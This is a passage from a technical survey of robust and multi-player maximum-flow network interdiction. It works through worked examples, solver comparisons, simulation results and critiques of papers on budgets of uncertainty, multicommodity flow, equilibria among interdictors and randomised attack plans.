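Chauhan's thesis instead selects A and B, which does not minimise the worst-case flow. It presents this plan as a compromise because the worst-case flow is lower than under the nominal plan (140 against 150) and the nominal flow is lower than under the all-worst-case plan (110 against 120). Both comparisons are correct, and some planners might prefer this plan. But Chauhan's own one-level program would also select A and C rather than A and B, because the three roads form a single cut and the program is exact here.

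The thesis's answer is best only if the uncertainty is settled before the interdictor chooses.

| Road at its highest capacity | Best roads to close | Remaining flow |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | 110 |
| B | B and C | 100 |
| C | B and C | 100 |

When the interdictor sees the capacities before choosing, the worst case is that road A has its highest capacity. The interdictor then closes A and B, and 110 units get through. An interdictor who must choose first cannot count on limiting the flow to 110 units by closing A and B, because C may have its highest capacity, in which case 140 units get through.

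One of the two derivations in the thesis uses this reversed order, placing the maximisation over uncertain values outside the minimisation over plans. The final program does not reverse the order, which is why it disagrees with the worked example. A planner can therefore check a robust model by listing the plans on a small network, finding the worst case for each, and comparing the best of these worst cases with the program's answer. The thesis compares only the cases with Γ = Π = 0, which cannot reveal an error in the order of events.

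### Solving large networks

Chauhan tested the model on grids in which the source connects to every node on the western edge and the sink to every node on the eastern edge. Nominal capacities ranged from 10 to 100, and each could rise by 10 to 30 percent. Removing each arc had a nominal cost of 100, which could rise by 10 to 30, and the interdiction budget was 2,000. He set Γ = 20 and Π = 2.

He compared Gurobi, a commercial solver, with three heuristics. The first uses Lagrangian relaxation, much as Royset and Wood do, replacing the interdiction budget and the constraints that define the thresholds with penalties in the objective. For given penalties, most of the computation is one maximum-flow problem. The heuristic then takes the minimum cut and chooses which of its arcs to remove by solving a robust knapsack problem, in which up to Π of the items may have their highest weight.

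The threshold device also solves the robust knapsack problem. For a fixed ζ, the interdictor sets aside Πζ of the budget, and each removal costs its nominal amount plus the part of its possible increase that exceeds ζ. Fixing ζ therefore gives an ordinary knapsack problem, which the heuristic solves for each useful value of ζ, keeping the best result. In the three-road example, ζ = 3 leaves a budget of 14 − 3 = 11 for removals that cost 5, 6 and 5, which is enough for any two of them.

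The second heuristic, a form of Benders decomposition, repeatedly generates a plan and a cut, finds the Γ largest capacity increases in that cut and adds them as a new constraint. The third, enhanced Benders, starts with ten rounds of Lagrangian relaxation and passes the best plan to the Benders stage. This combination gave the best balance of speed and quality.

| Grid | Arcs | Gurobi, average time | Enhanced Benders, average time | Average excess over Gurobi's flow |
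|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 9,803 | 8 minutes | 45 seconds | 0.57% |
| 100 × 100 | 39,603 | 5.4 hours | 4 minutes | 0.18% |
| 200 × 200 | 159,203 | 5.6 hours | 18 minutes | 0.06% |
| 500 × 500 | 998,003 | No plan after 12 hours | 95 minutes | – |

The tests used one network of the largest size and ten of every other size. Within the six-hour limit, Gurobi solved all ten of the smallest networks, but only one 100 × 100 network and one 200 × 200 network. Even when it ran out of time, its plans were good, with proven optimality gaps of at most 0.4 percent.

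The reported gaps for enhanced Benders were less than 5 percent, but they understate the real gaps, as Chauhan acknowledges. A true lower bound requires solving the master problem exactly, and he solves it with another heuristic. One reported gap is even negative (−0.16 percent), which is impossible with a valid bound. The comparison with Gurobi is better evidence that the plans are good. For Lagrangian relaxation by itself, the reported gaps were as high as 13 percent on the smallest networks, though its plans were never more than 1.44 percent worse than Gurobi's.

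These gaps all concern the one-level model, so a plan within 1 percent of that model's optimum could still be more than 1 percent from the best plan for the true worst case.

The 2024 article reports similar results. On average, each heuristic cut the running time by at least 85 percent compared with a commercial solver, and enhanced Benders had a gap below 5 percent on every test network.

### What the simulations measured

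Chauhan then tested the plans by simulation. He drew every capacity and removal cost at random from its full range, worked out which attacks succeeded and computed the remaining maximum flow. He made 1,000 draws for each 50 × 50 network, and the averages over the ten networks were as follows.

| Γ | Π | Flow the model predicts | Attacks that succeed | Average simulated flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
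| 0 | 0 | 4,040 | 51% | 4,837 |
| 20 | 2 | 4,378 | 57% | 4,786 |
| 40 | 2 | 4,542 | 57% | 4,787 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,480 | 79% | 4,508 |

Raising the capacity budget Γ from 20 to 40 raises the predicted flow by 4 percent but leaves the simulated flow almost unchanged. The simulated flow depends only on which arcs the interdictor attacks and how much is spent on each, and a larger Γ hardly affects either. According to Chauhan, Γ mainly determines how much extra capacity the model adds to its estimate after choosing the arcs. An arc's possible increase is also a percentage of its capacity in these tests, so the largest arcs tend to have the largest increases and the best targets stay much the same. Γ could matter much more in a network where some small arcs had very wide ranges.

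Raising the cost budget Π from 2 to 10 changes the outcome because, in the simulation, the interdictor assigns money to each attack in advance. An attack succeeds if its assigned money covers the cost drawn for it, and otherwise does no damage. The plan gives Π of the attacks enough money to cover their highest possible cost, so they always succeed. The others receive only their nominal cost, which is enough about half the time.

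The success rates follow from this rule. The numbers of attacks below are calculated from the costs, the budget and the reported success rates.

| Costs assumed | Attacks within a budget of 2,000 | Average number that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All nominal (Π = 0) | 20 | About 10 |
| Two at their highest (Π = 2) | 19 | About 11 |
| Ten at their highest (Π = 10) | 17 or 18 | About 14 |
| All at their highest | At least 15 | All of them |

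With two or three fewer attacks, about four more succeed. Chauhan did not simulate the last row, but it suggests that planning with all costs at their worst would do at least as well as Π = 10 in this test. The usual argument for a budget of uncertainty is the opposite, that such planning wastes resources.

The reason is that the simulation and the model treat money differently. The model requires only that the total cost stay within the budget, so money saved on a cheap attack can pay for an expensive one. The 19 attacks planned with Π = 2 would cost 1,900 on average, with a standard deviation of about 50, so if the interdictor could move money between attacks, the budget of 2,000 would cover all of them about 97 percent of the time. The simulation doesn't allow such transfers, and more than two-fifths of the attacks fail. A planner therefore needs a margin for each attack if teams set out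 with fixed resources, but can manage with a smaller margin for the whole plan if aircraft can be redirected during the operation.

Failed attacks also explain why the average simulated flow with Γ = 20 and Π = 2 is 9 percent above the model's worst case. That worst case covers high capacities and high total costs, but it assumes that every attack in a plan that fits the budget succeeds. When Chauhan widened the ranges to between 30 and 90 percent of the nominal values, the average simulated flow fell to 7 percent below the prediction. The failure rate stayed the same, but the wider ranges added more extra capacity to the model's estimate, which more than made up for the failures it still left out.

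### How much robust planning gains

With an interdiction budget of 2,000, the robust plan with Π = 10 reduces the simulated flow on the smallest networks by about 7 percent compared with a plan that ignores uncertainty. The gain is much larger when the interdictor can attack more arcs. The following averages are from the thesis. They all use Γ = 60, with Π = 60 for a budget of 10,000 and Π = 100 for a budget of 15,000.

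| Interdiction budget | Grid | Simulated flow, ignoring uncertainty | Simulated flow, robust plan | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 × 50 | 3,468 | 1,807 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100 × 100 | 8,219 | 6,450 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 200 × 200 | 19,088 | 17,245 | 10% |
| 15,000 | 50 × 50 | 3,813 | 834 | 78% |
| 15,000 | 100 × 100 | 7,477 | 4,580 | 39% |
| 15,000 | 200 × 200 | 17,655 | 14,715 | 17% |

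On the smallest networks, the plan that ignores uncertainty does worse with a budget of 15,000 units than with 10,000. The larger budget is just enough to remove an entire cut, which the model predicts will stop all flow, so the plan is to attack that cut. But the cut has more arcs, about half the attacks on them fail, and on average 3,813 units of flow get through instead of the predicted zero.

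In the article, Chauhan and colleagues report a larger reduction in simulated flow, of up to 89.5 percent. Chapagai and Gaire (2026), in *A Survey on Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Problem*, cite the article for a figure of 78 percent, which matches the thesis.

The thesis's comparison favors robust planning because the alternative is a planner who gives every attack only its nominal cost and accepts that half will fail. A sensible planner would add a margin even without a robust model. No removal in these tests can cost more than 130, so a planner with a budget of 15,000 could assign 130 to each of 115 attacks and be certain that all would succeed. The robust plan achieves about 114 successes on the 50 × 50 networks. Most of the 78 percent therefore seems to come from giving each attack enough of the budget, and the tests do not show how much the budgets of uncertainty add.

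## Planning against several flow players

Two smuggling rings on the same coast may run separate boats without interfering with each other, share boats under one leadership that decides whose goods travel, or compete for the same boats. An interdictor with a single budget needs a different model for each case, because the rings respond differently to losing the same arcs.

### Players who do not share capacity

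Give each player p separate capacities uₖᵖ, with a capacity of zero on any arc that player cannot use. The players may also have different sources and sinks. Once the interdictor has chosen a plan, each player faces an ordinary maximum-flow problem. The integer program therefore has the same form as the one for random capacities, with one scenario per player and a weight wᵖ in place of each probability:

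minimise Σₚ wᵖ Σₖ uₖᵖβₖᵖ
subject to αᵢᵖ − αⱼᵖ + βₖᵖ + xₖ ≥ 0 for every player p and every arc k = (i, j),
Σₖ rₖxₖ ≤ R.

Each player's source has label 0 and sink has label 1, and the same removal decisions xₖ apply to all players. The weight wᵖ is the importance of one unit of player p's flow. All the flows now happen, instead of just one.

Suppose the first player has two parallel arcs of capacity 5, the second has a single arc of capacity 7, and the interdictor can remove one arc.

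| Arc removed | First player's flow | Second player's flow | Total | Larger flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| One of capacity 5 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| The one of capacity 7 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The interdictor minimises the total flow by removing the arc of capacity 7, and the larger flow by removing an arc of capacity 5. The second choice also gives the lower weighted total if a unit of the first player's flow counts more than 1.4 times as much as a unit of the second's.

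To minimise the larger flow, the program minimises a variable z that must be at least as large as every player's remaining flow. This formulation is exact, unlike Chauhan's robust model, because each player has a separate cut. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) has a similar aim, but considers many plausible versions of one uncertain network instead of several known players.

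Minimizing a weighted sum of the players' flows can miss a sensible compromise. Suppose two players use the arcs of Network One. The two arcs out of s have capacities 10 and 5 for the first player, and 5 and 10 for the second. Removing one of these arcs leaves flows of 5 and 10, or 10 and 5. Removing an arc into t leaves 8 and 8, which minimizes the larger of the two flows. But no choice of weights selects this plan. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 8, while the smaller of the other two sums is at most 7.5.

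The program grows in proportion to the number of players. Tests on a related problem suggest that solving a single large program can handle this growth better than decomposition. Croella and colleagues choose one set of arcs to lengthen the shortest routes between many pairs of places. On 124 problems that included every pair, their compact program solved 116 and a decomposition method solved 13. The decomposition was, however, the fastest method on grids with a single pair.

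### The frontier between two flows

An interdictor who is unsure of the weights may want to see every pair of flows that no other plan dominates. *On the bicriterion maximum flow network interdiction problem* (Schäfer, Ruzika and colleagues, 2020) studies these pairs for two players with separate capacities on the same arcs.

The problem is hard even if every arc runs directly from s to t and costs 1 to remove. Against one player, the interdictor would simply remove the largest arcs. Against two, an arc that is large for one player may be small for the other, and Schäfer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any plan keeps both flows within given limits. (They describe this as deciding whether a given plan is undominated, which is a related but different question, because it asks whether no better plan exists.)

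Their proof starts from a knapsack problem and turns each item into two arcs, where P is the largest profit of any item.

| Arc | First player's capacity | Second player's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Item arc | P − the item's profit | The item's weight |
| Dummy arc | P | 0 |

The interdictor can remove half of the arcs. Packing an item means removing its dummy arc and keeping its item arc, and leaving it out means removing the item arc and keeping the dummy arc. Each packed item lowers the first player's flow by its profit and raises the second player's flow by its weight. Keeping both flows within their limits therefore means packing items with enough total profit without exceeding the weight limit.

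The same construction can produce a frontier with very many points. If there are ten items whose profits and weights are both 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the two capacities of each arc add up to 512. The two flows therefore add up to 5,120 whichever ten arcs remain, and no plan that removes ten arcs dominates another. The second player's flow can be any whole number from 0 to 1,023, so the frontier of this 20-arc network has 1,024 points. Adding another item in the same pattern doubles that number. Schäfer and colleagues prove exponential growth in a different way, from a known result about knapsack problems.

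They also give an algorithm for series-parallel networks, which can be built from single arcs by repeatedly joining two parts side by side or end to end. For each part and each budget, the algorithm keeps a list of undominated pairs of flows. When it joins two parts, it tries every way of dividing the budget between them.

- For parts side by side, it adds each player's flows.
- For parts end to end, it takes the smaller flow for each player.

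It then discards the dominated pairs. In the example based on Network One, the lists are as follows.

| Part | Budget 0 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two arcs out of s | (15, 15) | (5, 10), (10, 5) |
| Three arcs into t | (12, 12) | (8, 8) |
| Whole network | (12, 12) | (5, 10), (8, 8), (10, 5) |

The algorithm finds the compromise (8, 8), which using weights does not find. Its running time is pseudo-polynomial. It grows with the square of the budget, the cube of the number of arcs and the square of the largest capacity, apart from a logarithmic factor.

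If every removal costs 1, Schäfer and colleagues shorten the lists by rounding flows down to powers of 1 + ε. They claim the resulting frontier is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, but their proof misses a source of error. When two plans round to the same pair, the algorithm may keep the worse one, and this can happen again at every join. In a network with m arcs, rounding with ε/(2m) instead of ε fixes this. The total error then stays within a factor of 1 + ε (for ε up to 1), and the running time remains polynomial. The paper leaves open whether a similar approximation exists for unequal removal costs or for general networks.

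### Players who share capacity and cooperate

If the players share arcs and act as one, the flow player's problem is a multicommodity flow. Each commodity p has its own source and sink, and all commodities together must fit within each arc's capacity:

maximise Σₚ wᵖvᵖ
subject to conservation for every commodity p, and
Σₚ yₖᵖ ≤ uₖ(1 − xₖ) for every arc k.

Here vᵖ is the amount of commodity p that arrives. Opposite flows on a two-way link no longer cancel if they carry different commodities, such as food going east and ammunition going west, so the flows in both directions must share one capacity.

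The max-flow min-cut theorem no longer holds in general. Suppose towns A, B and C each have a two-way link of capacity 10 to a central hub, and each pair of towns wants to exchange goods. Every unit uses two links, and the three links have a total capacity of 30, so at most 15 units can travel. Sending 5 units between each pair achieves this. But separating all three towns from one another requires removing two links, with a total capacity of 20.

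The cut gives too high a number because it counts some flow twice. If the two cut links are those to B and C, goods between B and C cross both, so their five units count as ten. Adding the five units between A and B and the five between A and C gives 20.

The dual problem gives the right number because it allows fractional arc lengths. It assigns a length qₖ to every arc so that each route for commodity p has length at least wᵖ, and minimises Σₖ uₖqₖ. In the example, with weights of 1, giving each link a length of ½ makes every route between towns exactly 1 long, and the sum is 30 × ½ = 15. The random-threshold argument for a single commodity fails here because a threshold on the distance from A separates A from the other towns but leaves B and C together.

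Cuts still give a rough guide to whether a network can meet a given set of demands. In *An Approximate Max-Flow Min-Cut Relation for Undirected Multicommodity Flow, with Applications*, Klein, Rao and colleagues (1995) prove that a network with two-way links can do so if every cut's capacity exceeds the demand across it by a factor of order log C × log D, where C is the total capacity and D the total demand.

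The interdictor can still merge the two levels into one program if the labels may be fractional. Özçelik and Şahin do this in *Ensuring sustainable strategies for achieving multi-commodity maximum flow on a fuzzy network* for commodities with different priorities and several sources and sinks each. They use a large constant M to remove the products of variables. M can be set to the largest priority weight, because no arc needs a greater length.

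Requiring whole-number labels can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose the example also has a separate road of capacity 7 that carries a fourth commodity between two other towns, and the interdictor can remove one link.

| Link removed | Actual remaining flow | Value with whole-number labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 27 |
| One link to the hub | 17 | 17 |
| The separate road | 15 | 20 |

The best choice is the separate road, but the program with whole-number labels selects a link to the hub.

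Özçelik and Şahin also allow for vague capacities. Each arc has a lowest, a most likely and a highest capacity, a, b and c, and the planner picks a "feasibility degree" δ between 0 and 1. The model then uses the single capacity

δ(a + b)/2 + (1 − δ)(b + c)/2.

For a road with values of 6, 10 and 20, this gives 8 if δ = 1 and 15 if δ = 0. The paper treats a high δ as cautious because the flow is then less likely to exceed the true capacity. This is cautious for the flow player, but an interdictor worried about underestimating the flow should choose a low δ. The program took only seconds on each of the paper's artificial networks.

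A penalty on removed arcs can replace the products here too. If the flow player maximises weighted flow, a penalty of wᵖ for each unit of commodity p on a removed arc is enough, for the same reason that a penalty of 1 works with one commodity. *Algorithms for discrete and continuous multicommodity flow network interdiction problems* (Lim and Smith, 2006) studies a flow player who maximises profit. In tests on random networks, the penalty model was much faster than the model that replaced the products with extra constraints. According to Croella and colleagues, the penalties differ by arc and commodity and take polynomial time to compute. Some are large enough to make the flow player avoid removed arcs, while others only ensure that the optimal value is right. A planner who wants to read the opponent's likely routes from the solution needs the larger penalties.

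For partial damage, Lim and Smith give an exact algorithm that splits the problem into smaller pieces and a heuristic that estimates the optimal value.

### Flow among several groups of terminals

The three towns around the hub are also an example of multi-terminal interdiction, with each town as one group of nodes. *The multi-terminal maximum-flow network-interdiction problem* gives an exact program and an approximate one. The exact program represents the flow itself. The approximate program puts each group in a separate part of the network and minimises the capacity that remains between parts. This capacity can count the same flow twice, as the cut around B and C does.

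| | Exact program | Approximate program |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | About two thirds within 24 hours | All, in a few seconds each |
| Largest difference between the two objective values | – | 46.2% |
| Largest difference after recomputing the flow its plan leaves | – | 7.90% |

The approximate program is therefore much better at choosing arcs than at predicting the flow. A planner can remove the arcs it chooses and then compute the remaining flow separately by solving an ordinary linear program. The 7.90 percent is the worst result in these tests, and results on other networks could be worse.

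### Players who compete for capacity

When flow players compete, the interdictor has to predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of flows in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The single dualisation step then fails. Each player has only the capacity that the others leave free, so the objective of player p's dual is

Σₖ (uₖ(1 − xₖ) − the other players' flow on arc k) qₖᵖ.

This multiplies one player's variables by another's. Merging all the minimisations would also let the interdictor choose the players' flows, even though each player chooses its own.

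The game may also have many equilibria. Suppose one road runs from town 1 to town 2 and another from town 2 to town 3, each with capacity 10. Shipper X uses both roads, Y uses only the first and Z uses only the second. If X fills both roads, Y and Z can send nothing, and the total is 10. If X sends nothing, Y and Z send 10 each, and the total is 20. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no shipper can send more while the others keep their flows.

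With several flow players, an attack can help them as a group, which cannot happen with a single player. If X has filled both roads and the interdictor destroys X's private access road, the total delivered can rise from 10 to 20.

When each player wants to send as much flow as possible, a cautious interdictor does not need to predict the equilibrium. The flows that maximise the total are always an equilibrium, since a player who could send more while the others stayed the same would raise the total. The cooperative program therefore gives the worst case over all equilibria. An interdictor needs a more detailed model only to take advantage of the rivalry between players.

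This argument fails if traffic causes congestion. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) studies players whose cost per unit on an arc rises linearly with the arc's total flow. Each player ignores the extra cost to the others, so the equilibrium can differ from the best joint routing. In *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009), two source-sink pairs bargain over shared capacity, starting from the flows each would get if they failed to agree. With one shared arc of capacity 10 and fallback flows of 0 and 4, players with equal bargaining power split the remaining 6 units evenly and send 3 and 7.

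Neither model includes an interdictor. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) reviews other maximum-flow games, in which the players are usually arcs, sometimes nodes and only rarely source-sink pairs. An interdictor facing rival shippers can therefore use this literature to describe their behaviour, but it offers no ready-made method for choosing which arcs to remove.

### Several interdictors

Police forces in different countries may also attack the same network without a common plan. In *Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games*, Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues (2015) give each interdictor a budget and an opponent, and all the interdictors may face the same opponent. The interdictors do not try to hinder one another, and the opponents do not interact. The general model covers maximum flow, but the results concern interdictors who lengthen their opponents' shortest routes.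 Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues (2021) also study the shortest-route case in *Equilibrium strategies for multiple interdictors on a common network*.

If interdictors can lengthen arcs by any amount, an equilibrium always exists. If they can only lengthen each arc by a fixed amount or leave it alone, an equilibrium without randomised choices may not exist, although one does when all the interdictors have the same source and target.

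Even interdictors with the same goal can reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agencies each remove one arc from Network Two. They could stop all flow by removing both arcs out of s. But if each removes a different arc into t, 4 units remain, and neither agency can improve on this alone because switching to an arc out of s would leave 8. Sreekumaran and colleagues measure such losses by the price of anarchy, the best coordinated result divided by the result at the worst equilibrium. Here coordination would reduce the flow by 12 and the worst equilibrium by 8, so the price of anarchy is 1.5.

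Their existence proof for gradual interdiction does not extend to maximum flow. The length of the shortest route is concave in the interdictors' effort because it is the smallest of several linear functions. The interdictors want to maximise this length, so the standard theorem on equilibria applies. If effort reduces capacities linearly, and no arc loses more than its full capacity, the remaining flow is concave for the same reason. But the interdictors want to minimise it, so the theorem does not apply.

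## Changing who moves first and who sees what

In the basic problem, the flow player sees which arcs have been removed before routing any flow. A smuggler who must route the trucks before learning where the police are has less information, and the interdictor can exploit this by choosing targets at random.

### Hiding the plan

If the flow player can see the plan, an interdictor who removes one arc from Network Two leaves at least 8 units. Suppose instead that the interdictor tosses a coin to choose between the two arcs out of s. The flow player knows about the coin toss but not its result, and loses whatever was on the removed arc. Every unit leaves s on one of these arcs, so the flow player loses half the flow on average. The arcs into t can carry only 12 units, so at most 6 arrive on average.

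The flow player can guarantee 6 by using the earlier flow of 12 units, which puts at most 6 on any arc. Therefore, neither player can improve on 6.

The linear relaxation of Wood's program gave the same numbers, removing half of each arc out of s for a bound of 6. An interdictor cannot remove half an arc, but can remove an arc with probability one half. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* proves that for a single removal, this linear program always gives the best probabilities. In Network One, the relaxation bound is 5, which the interdictor can reach with a visible plan, so hiding the plan gains nothing.

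*Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (Dahan and Amin, 2016) describes an older game, by Washburn and Wood (1995), in which an evader picks one route and an interdictor inspects one arc to maximize the chance of detection. If neither player sees the other's choice, a maximum-flow computation solves the game. Let pₖ be the probability that inspecting arc k detects an evader who uses it. Each arc k has capacity 1/pₖ, and V is the capacity of the minimum cut. The interdictor inspects each arc of that cut with probability (1/pₖ)/V, so an evader who crosses the cut once is detected with probability 1/V, whichever of its arcs they use. The evader can keep the probability of detection from exceeding 1/V by choosing each route with probability proportional to the flow it carries in a maximum flow.

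Suppose inspections detect the evader half the time on one arc out of s, every time on the other, and 40 percent of the time on each arc into t. The minimum cut consists of the two arcs out of s, with capacity 2 + 1 = 3. The interdictor spends two thirds of the inspections on the arc where they work only half the time, because the evader would always use that arc if it were inspected less often.

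### How much hiding can gain

With R removals, hiding the plan can reduce the remaining flow by a factor of at most R + 1, and *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* shows that this limit is tight. The earlier network, with 11 arcs of capacity 1,000 followed by 1,000 arcs of capacity 1, nearly reaches this limit. With 10 removals, the best visible plan leaves 990 units. A hidden plan that removes all but one of the 11 large arcs, chosen at random, leaves an average of at most 1,000/11, or about 91.

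The gain also depends on what the flow player can do after the attack. In the paper's path-based model, the flow player fixes complete routes in advance. In its arc-based model, they plan an amount for each arc and can redirect flow after the attack, but no arc may carry more than its planned amount.

The two models differ only when the interdictor can remove at least two arcs. Suppose 12 arcs of capacity 1 and one arc of capacity 18 run from s to m, three arcs of unlimited capacity run from m to t, and the interdictor can remove two arcs.

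| What the flow player can do | Best targets | Expected flow |
|---|---|---|
| Route after seeing the removed arcs | The large arc and a small one | 11 |
| Redirect flow within the planned amounts | Two arcs into t, chosen at random | 10 |
| Only follow routes fixed in advance | The large arc, and an arc into t chosen at random | 8 |

In the arc-based model, the flow player plans to send 30 units, with 10 on each arc into t. Attacking the large arc and one arc into t is then a poor choice, because the 12 units that still reach m can all use the other two arcs. If the routes are fixed, the units bound for the removed arc cannot switch to another.

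A leak would make some of these plans much worse. If the flow player learns which two arcs into t are gone, it can send all 30 units through the third. The plan for fixed routes is safer because it always removes the large arc and never leaves more than 12.

The relaxation bound for this example is 6, below all three values. It subtracts the flow on each removed arc separately, so it subtracts a unit of flow twice if the unit's route uses both removed arcs. For two removals, the path-based value is at most 4/3 of the bound, and this example reaches that ratio.

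### Why hidden plans are hard to compute

For any fixed number of removals, a linear program of polynomial size solves the arc-based model. If the number of removals is part of the input, the model is strongly NP-hard.

The path-based model took longer to settle. Du and Chandrasekaran published a proof in 2007 that it is NP-hard with two removals, and *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* relied on that proof. Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, found a flaw in the proof. It correctly showed that checking the constraints of the dual problem is NP-hard. This makes it hard to optimise arbitrary objectives under those constraints, but not necessarily the interdictor's objective, in which the attack probabilities have zero coefficients. Each network in the proof also had a cut of only two arcs, so the interdictor could stop all flow and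 the answer was always 0.

Matuschke (2025), in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, proves the result for every fixed number of removals above one. For two removals, he starts with a version in which the interdictor may remove two arcs together only if the pair is on a list of permitted pairs.

Any graph can be turned into a network that has a bundle of ℓ parallel arcs of capacity 1 for each edge, with the bundles joined end to end. In each bundle, two of the arcs represent the edge's endpoints, one arc for each. A pair of arcs is on the permitted list only if both represent the same vertex. The flow player must send ℓ units, which fills every arc. Removing a permitted pair destroys only 1 unit if exactly the same flow passes through both arcs, and more than 1 otherwise.

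If the flow player can hold the loss to 1 for every permitted pair, each route corresponds to a set of vertices with no edges between them. These sets form a fractional colouring of the graph, in which the weights add up to ℓ and the sets containing each vertex have a total weight of 1. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-complete. In the rest of the proof, Matuschke builds an ordinary network that has the same effect as the list of permitted pairs.

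Hiding the plan therefore helps the interdictor but makes the best plan harder to find. With two visible removals, the interdictor can find the best plan by checking every pair of arcs. When the number of removals is part of the input, Matuschke shows that no compact integer program like Wood's can describe the hidden problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses (the hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes). The known approximation ratios grow in proportion to the number of removals, though he reports no proof that a constant ratio is impossible.

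### When shipments and attacks cost money

In Dahan and Amin's model, both players move at the same time. The flow player pays for transport, and the interdictor pays for each arc it attacks instead of having a fixed budget.

Suppose a single road has capacity 10. The flow player earns 4 for each unit delivered and pays 1 for each unit sent. The interdictor gains 2 for each unit destroyed and pays 10 to attack the road. In equilibrium, the interdictor attacks with probability 3/4, so each unit sent earns an average of 1, which equals its transport cost. The flow player sends 10 units with probability 1/2, so an attack destroys goods worth an average of 10 to the interdictor, which equals the cost of the attack.

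If deliveries become worth 5 each, the interdictor attacks with probability 4/5, but the flow player ships no more often than before, because each player's probabilities depend on the other's gains and costs.

For a class of larger networks, Dahan and Amin construct an equilibrium from a minimum cut and a maximum flow with the lowest transport cost. They also show that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. The ordinary minimum cut is the right target because they assume the cost of attacking an arc is proportional to its capacity. Matuschke cites later work showing that the path-based game can be solved in polynomial time when the interdictor pays for each arc and has no fixed limit.

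### Unequal and missing information

The interdictor may know more about the network than the flow player. Suppose a smuggler has one boat and believes it can deliver 10 units by one river and 8 by another. The interdictor knows that low water has cut the first river's capacity to 5. Left alone, the smuggler chooses the first river and delivers 5 units. Closing that river would make the smuggler use the second and deliver 8. Attacking a route that the opponent overestimates can therefore be worse than doing nothing.

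*Robust Network Enhancement* reviews two models of unequal information. Azizi and Seifi consider an opponent who sees which arcs the interdictor has attacked but does not know how much longer each now takes to cross. Punla-Green and colleagues consider an opponent who trusts nominal values while the interdictor allows for errors in them.

Randomising can also help an interdictor who lacks information against a flow player who sees everything. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction games* (Sadana and Delage, 2020) studies an interdictor who does not know the probability distribution of the capacities and plans for the worst distribution in a given range.

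Suppose two tunnels can each carry 10 units, and repairs will reduce one to 4, but the interdictor doesn't know which. An interdictor who commits to closing one tunnel must allow for the other carrying 10. Choosing by coin toss leaves an average of 7 whichever tunnel is under repair, because 10 and 4 are equally likely. If the interdictor knew the probability that each tunnel was under repair, closing the one less likely to be under repair would do at least as well as the coin toss.

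The coin toss itself adds risk, so if the interdictor cares only about the worst half of outcomes, the result is still 10. Sadana and Delage therefore apply conditional value-at-risk to the random plan and the random capacities together. An earlier approach averaged over the random plan first, which would give 7 here no matter how cautious the interdictor was. Sadana and Delage show that this earlier approach can select a strategy that makes high flows more likely than an available alternative would.

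In their tests, the interdictor removed one arc from a small network, using 20 sampled sets of capacities. With the widest range of distributions, randomising made no difference in 78 of 100 trials, gained less than 1 percent in 14, and gained an average of 4.7 percent in the other eight. In those eight, it also did better on 100,000 fresh samples, by an average of 19 percent, though this average covers only trials already selected for a gain. The tests also averaged the worst 95 percent of outcomes, which is nearly the plain average, so they are weak evidence about a very cautious interdictor.

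### Routing before the attack

In some systems, the flow player must commit to a routing that the interdictor can see before attacking. In Network Two, sending 6 units on each arc out of s still guarantees 6. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* proves that an interdictor who chooses at random without seeing the routing can always do exactly as well on average as one who sees it.

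The flow player's problem is called maximum robust flow when the routes are fixed, and adaptive maximum flow when the flow player can redirect flow within the planned amounts.

The worst case for a robust flow depends on the paths the flow takes as well as the amount on each arc. In the network with 12 small arcs and one large arc, suppose the large arc carries 12 units, each small arc carries 1, and each arc into t carries 8. If the flow from the large arc is spread evenly over the arcs into t, the worst pair of removals leaves 8 units. But if one arc into t carries only flow from the small arcs, removing it and the large arc leaves 4. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017) gives a similar example in which the same arc flows have a robust value of either 1 or 0, depending on the paths.

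The flow player's problem is easy in two cases. With one removal, the flow player's worst loss is the largest flow on any arc, so a linear program finds the best flow. If every arc has capacity 1, Disser and Matuschke show that any maximum flow is also a maximum robust flow. Each removal destroys at most 1 unit, and an interdictor who attacks a minimum cut can always destroy 1 unit per removal.

Neither model lets an arc carry more than its planned amount after an attack. This is restrictive in Network Two, where the surviving arc out of s carries 6 units but could carry 8. Ghosh and Jaillet (2019), in *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, allow flow from an attacked arc to use spare capacity on neighbouring arcs. They alternate between two steps:

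1. The network operator finds the best flow against every attack found so far, taking transport costs into account.
2. The adversary finds the most damaging attack on that flow, which joins the list.

The process stops when the two players' values are equal. On large networks, heuristics choose the attack, either by adding one arc at a time or by searching separate parts of the network. If they miss the worst attack, the method overstates the guaranteed flow.

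*Protection of Flows under Targeted Attacks* (Matuschke, McCormick and colleagues, 2016) replaces the destruction of arcs with theft from individual shipments. Each arc has a cost per unit stolen, so the thief robs each shipment at the cheapest arc on its route, starting with the shipments that are cheapest to rob.

Suppose a weakly guarded route can carry 10 units, which cost 1 each to steal, and a well-guarded route can carry 6, which cost 3 each. If the flow player fills both routes, a thief with a budget of 12 steals all 10 units from the weak route and 2/3 of a unit from the other, so 5.33 units arrive. If the flow player used only the well-guarded route, the thief would steal 4 units and only 2 would arrive. Using the weak route helps because stealing its 10 units takes up 10 of the thief's budget of 12.

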